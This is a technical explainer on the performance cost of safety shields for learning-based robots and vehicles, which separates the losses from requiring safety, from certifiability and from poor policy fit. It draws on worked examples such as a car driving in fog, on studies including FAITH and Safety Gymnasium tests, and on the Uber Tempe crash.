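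J_free − J_safe is the loss from requiring safety. J_safe − J_cert is the further loss from limiting the machine to actions that someone can prove safe. J_cert − J_actual is the loss from a policy that fits its shield badly, for instance because it was trained without one. None of the three can be negative, because each group of policies includes the next.

Researchers who work on shields usually write about "conservatism" rather than the "price of certifiability", which is not an established term. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) has a section on the "price of certification", but that section is about the accuracy a statistical approximation loses because of its choice of coordinates.

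Yun and colleagues prove that the best return possible under their shield can't exceed the best safe return, and that the two are equal if at least one of the best safe policies passes all the shield's checks. A shield can therefore forbid many safe actions and still allow the best safe return, as long as one of the best safe policies never takes those actions.

### Fog and following distance

Suppose fog limits the car's view to 25 m of clear road at every moment. Its brakes can deliver 8 m/s², so it can stop within that distance from √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 m/s. If the engineers can certify only 6 m/s² of braking, the shield must limit the car to √(2 × 6 × 25) = 17.3 m/s. The table also includes a planner that ignores the fog and drives at the speed limit of 25 m/s, and a badly fitting policy that averages 16 m/s.

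| Driver | Speed | Extra loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the fog | 25 m/s | – | – |
| Best safe policy | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | Having to be safe |
| Best certified policy | 17.3 m/s | 2.7 m/s | Price of certifiability |
| Badly fitting policy | 16 m/s | 1.3 m/s | Poor fit with the shield |

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so with a quarter less braking, a vehicle needs to drive only 13% slower to stop in the same distance. A kilometre that took 50 seconds then takes 58.

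The price can be much higher for traffic as a whole. In the earlier example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car at 20 m/s had to keep a gap of 40.4 m if it could guarantee braking at 4 m/s², and 22.0 m if it could guarantee 6 m/s². If each car is 5 m long, the number that can pass a point in one lane each hour is

3,600 × speed / (car length + gap)

This gives about 1,590 vehicles per hour with the longer gap and 2,670 with the shorter one. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s² but the engineers can certify only 4 m/s², the lane loses 40% of its capacity. The longer gap delays each car by less than a second, the time it takes to cover the extra 18.4 m. But if 2,000 cars an hour arrive at the lane with the longer gaps, the queue grows by about 410 cars every hour.

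Both figures are upper limits for a steady stream of traffic in which nobody changes lanes. The longer gap is about two seconds, which driving instructors recommend, so the more cautious shield would not reduce the road's capacity compared with drivers who follow that advice.

### A filter that costs nothing

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect shield costs nothing compared with the best safe policy, provided the policy trains with the shield and keeps it afterwards. The theorem has four main premises:

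- A perfect shield exists, meaning one that overrides only actions that aren't truly safe, and its rule never changes.
- Every training episode starts in Ω*, the largest control-invariant set.
- The laws of motion and the rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm is one that converges on ordinary problems of this kind.

The proof compares two ways of choosing an action. The best safe policy chooses the highest-value action from the safe ones. The shielded learner chooses from all actions, but the value of each is the value of the action the shield outputs for it. Since the shield outputs only safe actions, and can output every one of them, the maximum value is the same in both cases.

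For example, the car 27.2 m from the lorry can brake, coast, or accelerate at 2 or 3 m/s². Suppose braking is worth 3 points and coasting 5, and the shield turns both accelerations into braking. For the shielded learner, the four actions are then worth 3, 5, 3 and 3. The highest value is 5, for coasting, as it would be if the accelerations were not on the list.

This holds in every state, so the two problems have the same equation for the value of a state. With a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the best returns must be equal. The shielded environment is also a Markov decision process, so the algorithm converges, although it must still explore the environment thoroughly. The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

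The theorem shows that training can eliminate the loss from poor fit. It does not reduce the loss from having to be safe, and it excludes the loss from certifiability by assuming a perfect shield, which accepts every truly safe action. The same argument works for an imperfect shield that keeps the machine in a smaller control-invariant set and accepts every action that keeps it there. With enough training, the learner then reaches the best return this shield allows, and the only remaining loss relative to the best safe policy is the loss from certifiability.

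### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it gets a higher reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall.

The researchers built two shields from neural networks. One looks up an estimated safety value for the current state. The other simulates a backup manoeuvre for up to 100 steps and checks that the car comes to a stop. They compared the shields with Constrained Policy Optimization and an unshielded learner whose episodes ended at the first violation, and trained each method five times.

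The shield that simulates a stop had no violations in either task. The shield with the estimated value had some, but fewer than either comparison method. In Goal, both shielded policies earned about the same return as the unshielded one, and Constrained Policy Optimization reached that level only after much longer training. In Circle, the policy with the simulated stop learned fastest and earned the highest return.

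In that last result, the unshielded learner could have chosen the same actions as the shielded one but had not found them, so the shield did not beat the unconstrained optimum. For the same reason, a shield may still lower the achievable return even when the shielded learner matches an unshielded one. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so the gap between it and the shielded policies' return can't be measured.

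### Can anyone build a perfect filter?

Engineers can build a perfect shield only if they know Ω* exactly. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' study has sensors that output 40 or 72 numbers, far too many for the grid method, so the researchers used approximations. The shield that used the estimated value was not fully safe, and it is unknown how many safe actions the other shield rejected.

Engineers can get close to Ω* on small problems. For a vehicle with three state variables, Yun and colleagues compared the set covered by their learned backup manoeuvre with a numerical estimate of Ω*. With a longer manoeuvre than in their main tests, the learned set covered 98.18% of the estimate, measured at a single speed. Certifiability should therefore reduce performance only slightly here, unless the missing 2% contains the most rewarding states, as it might for the car passing a parked lorry.

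A shield can be as permissive as its model allows and still restrict the real machine more than safety requires. If the model allows for any braking deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s², its largest control-invariant set limits the car in the fog to 17.3 m/s. The safety theorem holds in the model, but on a dry road the car drives 2.7 m/s slower than it safely could. Better measurements can recover this speed, but better algorithms can't, which is why adaptive shields narrow their bounds on braking as data comes in.

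### What proofs cost planners

Research on route planning provides some of the most direct evidence of how much performance is lost when plans must be certified. *Planning to Stop* (2026) set 139 tasks for robots that aren't round, so their orientation matters in tight spaces. An existing planner found routes for 119 tasks, but the software could certify a way of stopping for only 13 of them within 15 seconds. A method designed for certification managed 61, which still left more than half of the 139 tasks without a certificate. The comparison puts the existing planner at a disadvantage, because the software first had to convert its routes into a form that the checker accepts.

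A planner can fail to certify a route even when a safe one exists. The planner in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) returned 15 certified paths and refused 14 problems. For 13 of those 14, other planning runs had found a path that passes certification. Those 13 refusals were a pure loss, though a robot can try again after a refusal. Certification didn't slow planning here. The first certified answer typically took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds for an uncertified planner.

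Safety constraints sometimes lengthen a robot's route. *SCOPE* (2026) plans routes through unknown space and lets the robot enter only areas that it has confirmed to be free. In one scene its routes averaged 136 to 153 m, compared with 108 m for a simpler search. Another planner in the same tests also kept to confirmed space but could not look up through an opening before climbing. It succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts in one scene and none of 20 in another.

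*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) gives an extreme version of the level-crossing problem described earlier. The main controller moves a machine safely back and forth between two states, but the machine will crash if the backup controller takes over in the second. A shield that requires a working backup after every action will therefore never let the machine leave the first state.

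### All three losses in one experiment

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, provide numbers for all three losses on the same task. Their method trains a neural network to estimate Q, the worst violation that will follow an action even if the machine behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A second network, the filter, learns to correct the policy's commands by minimising

‖u_act − u_des‖² + λ × max(0, Q + δ)

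The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions whose estimate is not below zero by at least a margin δ. The weight λ grows during training until the safety penalty dominates. If no action is safe, the same formula favours the one with the least predicted harm. The policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter in place.

In the simplest test, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units from it. The best safe controller is known exactly for this problem.

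| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified barrier, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Policy trained with an exact barrier | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy trained without the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| Simplified barrier, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |

The safety requirement reduces performance by at least 32 points, because an unconstrained planner would do at least as well as the loose barrier. The exact barrier loses a further 0.03 points, roughly as the theorem of Oh and colleagues predicts for a perfect shield. The cautious barrier loses 22 points, but this is only a rough guide to the performance lost to certifiability, since that barrier ignores the limit on acceleration and was not completely safe. Training the FAITH policy without its filter loses about 10 points, and on the Circle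 task it cut the return from 19.20 to 8.96.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping out of areas that represented people. Without a filter, 80.37% of 4,096 walks were safe. With FAITH, 99.95% were safe (all but two), and the return was 97% of what it was without a filter. Two cautious settings of a simplified barrier were equally safe, but their returns were 86% and 90% of the unfiltered value. A looser setting had almost exactly the same return as FAITH, but about 12 of its walks were unsafe.

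FAITH's 3% loss is the performance the robot gave up to be safe in nearly every simulated walk. Because FAITH offers no formal guarantee, this figure doesn't measure the effect of certification. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, the return fell much further, from 123 to 80, partly because the robot would sacrifice its balance and fall away from the protected area. Only 85.45% of those runs were safe.

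### Learning with the filter

A policy that never trained with its filter can lose more than efficiency. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made simulated four-legged robots play a touchdown game on a 5.2 m by 3 m field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In one version, both robots tried to reach the opposite end. In the second, one robot attacked while the other defended.

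The researchers trained one set of policies with a learned filter in place. They trained four other sets by common methods without the filter, then tested those policies both alone and with it added. The table shows the share of games won.

| Training method | Both attack: alone | Both attack: filter added | Attack and defence: alone | Attack and defence: filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
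| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Self-tuning penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

When both robots attacked, adding the filter raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points but hardly changed who won. Wu and colleagues explain that the policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. In the attack-and-defence game, though, the filter lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to 22 points. Similarly, in PS2-RL, adding the shield only after training increased the drone's tracking errors by more than 40%.

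Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem of Oh and colleagues to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. The learned filter was not perfect, and even the best-trained robot broke a safety rule in about 10% of games. Against a human, the robot trained with the filter succeeded in 7 of 10 rounds in each role, while the next-best robot succeeded in 5 and 6, but ten rounds per role are too few to show that one was better.

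### Intervention rates and chattering

How often a shield intervenes can be a misleading measure of its cost, as the car in the fog shows. If the car makes a decision every tenth of a second, it also has to allow for the distance it covers before the next one, which lowers its best steady speed from 20 to 19.2 m/s. Suppose the policy ignores the fog and always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

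| Shield and policy | Average speed | Intervention rate | Ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking replaces unsafe commands | 18.8 m/s | 20% | Brakes hard twice a second |
| Projection to the nearest safe command | 19.2 m/s | 100% | Smooth |
| Policy trained with the shield | 19.2 m/s | 0% | Smooth |

When the replacement command is full braking, the car speeds up to 19.2 m/s, brakes for one step to 18.4 m/s and speeds up again. This repeated switching, which engineers call "chattering", makes the ride rough but slows the car by only 2%. With projection, the shield changes every command, but the car still drives as well as it safely can.

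Real tests show the same mismatch. The shield on the one-tenth-scale racing car described earlier intervened in 58% of steps, and the car avoided every collision. Miller and colleagues trained two switches to choose between an experimental controller and a backup in a cruise-control task. The switch trained to favour the experimental controller used it 65.3% of the time and kept an average distance of 12.3 from the car ahead. The switch trained to hold a position behind that car used the experimental controller only 5.6% of the time, yet stayed slightly closer, at 11.6.

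Intervention rates are more useful for comparing shields around the same policy. In three versions of the cruise-control task, a switch based on reachable sets let the experimental controller act 12% to 19% of the time, and a learned switch let it act 54% to 72% of the time. The order reversed when Miller and colleagues gave a steered vehicle an obstacle to avoid. There, the controller acted about 77% of the time with the reachable-set switch and about 52% with the learned one. The learned switch had no violations in these tests, but its guarantee holds only if training finds the true optimum, which nobody checked.

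### Computing time

Slow checks also cost speed. In the tests by Miller and colleagues, the switch based on reachable sets took about 5 milliseconds per decision in the simplest case and 876 milliseconds for a group of four aircraft following a leader. The learned switch took between 3 and 7 milliseconds throughout. If the car in the fog has to wait T seconds between decisions, its top speed v satisfies

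v²/16 + Tv = 25

With a delay of 876 milliseconds, the limit drops to 14.2 m/s, a larger reduction than certifying the weaker brakes caused. A shield that needs less than a millisecond, as PS2-RL does, barely lowers the limit.

A learned correction can be faster than a search. When Zhang and colleagues replaced FAITH's filter with a search through 1,025 candidate actions, each decision took 18 times as long, and the results were no better. But the faster method lacks proof, because nobody has verified the network that makes the corrections.

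### False alarms and the Tempe crash

A false alarm is an intervention against an action that was actually safe. Some false alarms come from conservative proofs and others from sensors reporting obstacles that aren't there. MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars* describes traditional safety monitors as often failing to intervene or intervening unnecessarily. More than half of the failed checks on Pek's Munich drive were false alarms.

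Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. If a shield runs ten checks a second and wrongly brakes hard in one check out of 100,000, it will brake without cause about once every 2.8 hours of driving. If a real emergency arises once in 1,000 hours, passengers will experience about 360 false alarms for every real emergency. Developers may then be tempted to switch the system off, as F-16 pilots might have done with Auto GCAS.

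On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), identifies the car as a modified Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system.

The software classified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward* explains that the software treated her as a new object each time, so it could not use her earlier movement to predict a collision. KQED reports the NTSB's finding that the system detected the need for hard braking only 1.3 seconds before impact. Braking at 8 m/s² for 1.3 seconds reduces a car's speed by about 10 m/s.

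The car did not brake because Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control. The NTSB's preliminary report, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) quotes, gives the reason as "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". A feature called "action suppression" also held back extreme manoeuvres in the last second. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking too, whose radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Emergency braking therefore depended on the human driver, but the system was not designed to alert the driver, who braked only after the impact.

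The crash shows what can happen when developers deal with false alarms by removing protection. It is not evidence against certified shields, because none of these accounts describes one. Waiting a moment to confirm a hazard can be reasonable, but the shield has to include the wait in its stopping distance. In the fog, a car that waits one second before braking may drive at no more than 13.5 m/s. If the speed is not lowered to allow for the wait, the car uses up distance it needs for stopping before it starts to brake.

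### What makes a fair baseline

The performance loss attributed to a shield depends on what it is compared with. Any shield seems to lose more when the baseline planner ignores collisions, especially if that planner's crashes count as successes. In *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, the uncertified planner reported success on 21 problems for which its paths failed certification. Further checks confirmed 18 of those failures, and the other three were borderline. By reported successes alone, this planner would have ranked above the one with 15 certified paths.

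A badly trained comparison policy makes it look as if the shield doesn't reduce performance. The comparison also depends on how much effort goes into tuning each method. For example, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for one of their shields and kept the best, but used Constrained Policy Optimization exactly as the benchmark supplied it.

The best safe policy is the right baseline for measuring how much performance is lost to certifiability. Oh and colleagues call this policy an "oracle" because no practical algorithm can find it in general, though researchers can compute it for small problems. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (Wang, Dhande and Bansal, 2024) turns the rule about which states are safe into a rule about which commands are allowed in each state at each time. Dynamic programming can then find the best policy that obeys this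 rule, as the paper demonstrates on a two-dimensional problem.

The reference policy also needs the same sensors, physical limits and information as the shielded one. In the fog, the certified car is 2.7 m/s slower than a car whose safe policy is given the brakes' actual deceleration of 8 m/s², and just as fast as one whose policy is given only the range of 6 to 8 m/s². Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a study should state what information its reference policy has.

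For larger machines, researchers can still isolate a loss by changing one thing at a time. They can measure the performance lost to a more cautious shield by comparing it with a less cautious one, using policies with the same training budget. To measure the loss from a poor fit between policy and shield, they can train one policy with the shield and another without it, then test both behind that shield.

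The choice of metric also matters. *CSymPlan* (2026), which plans movements for robot arms, counts completed tasks, safe stops and violations separately. It also reports the combined rate of tasks that ended in success or a safe stop. This rate is a good check on safety, but it doesn't measure performance, since a robot that never moved would score 100%.
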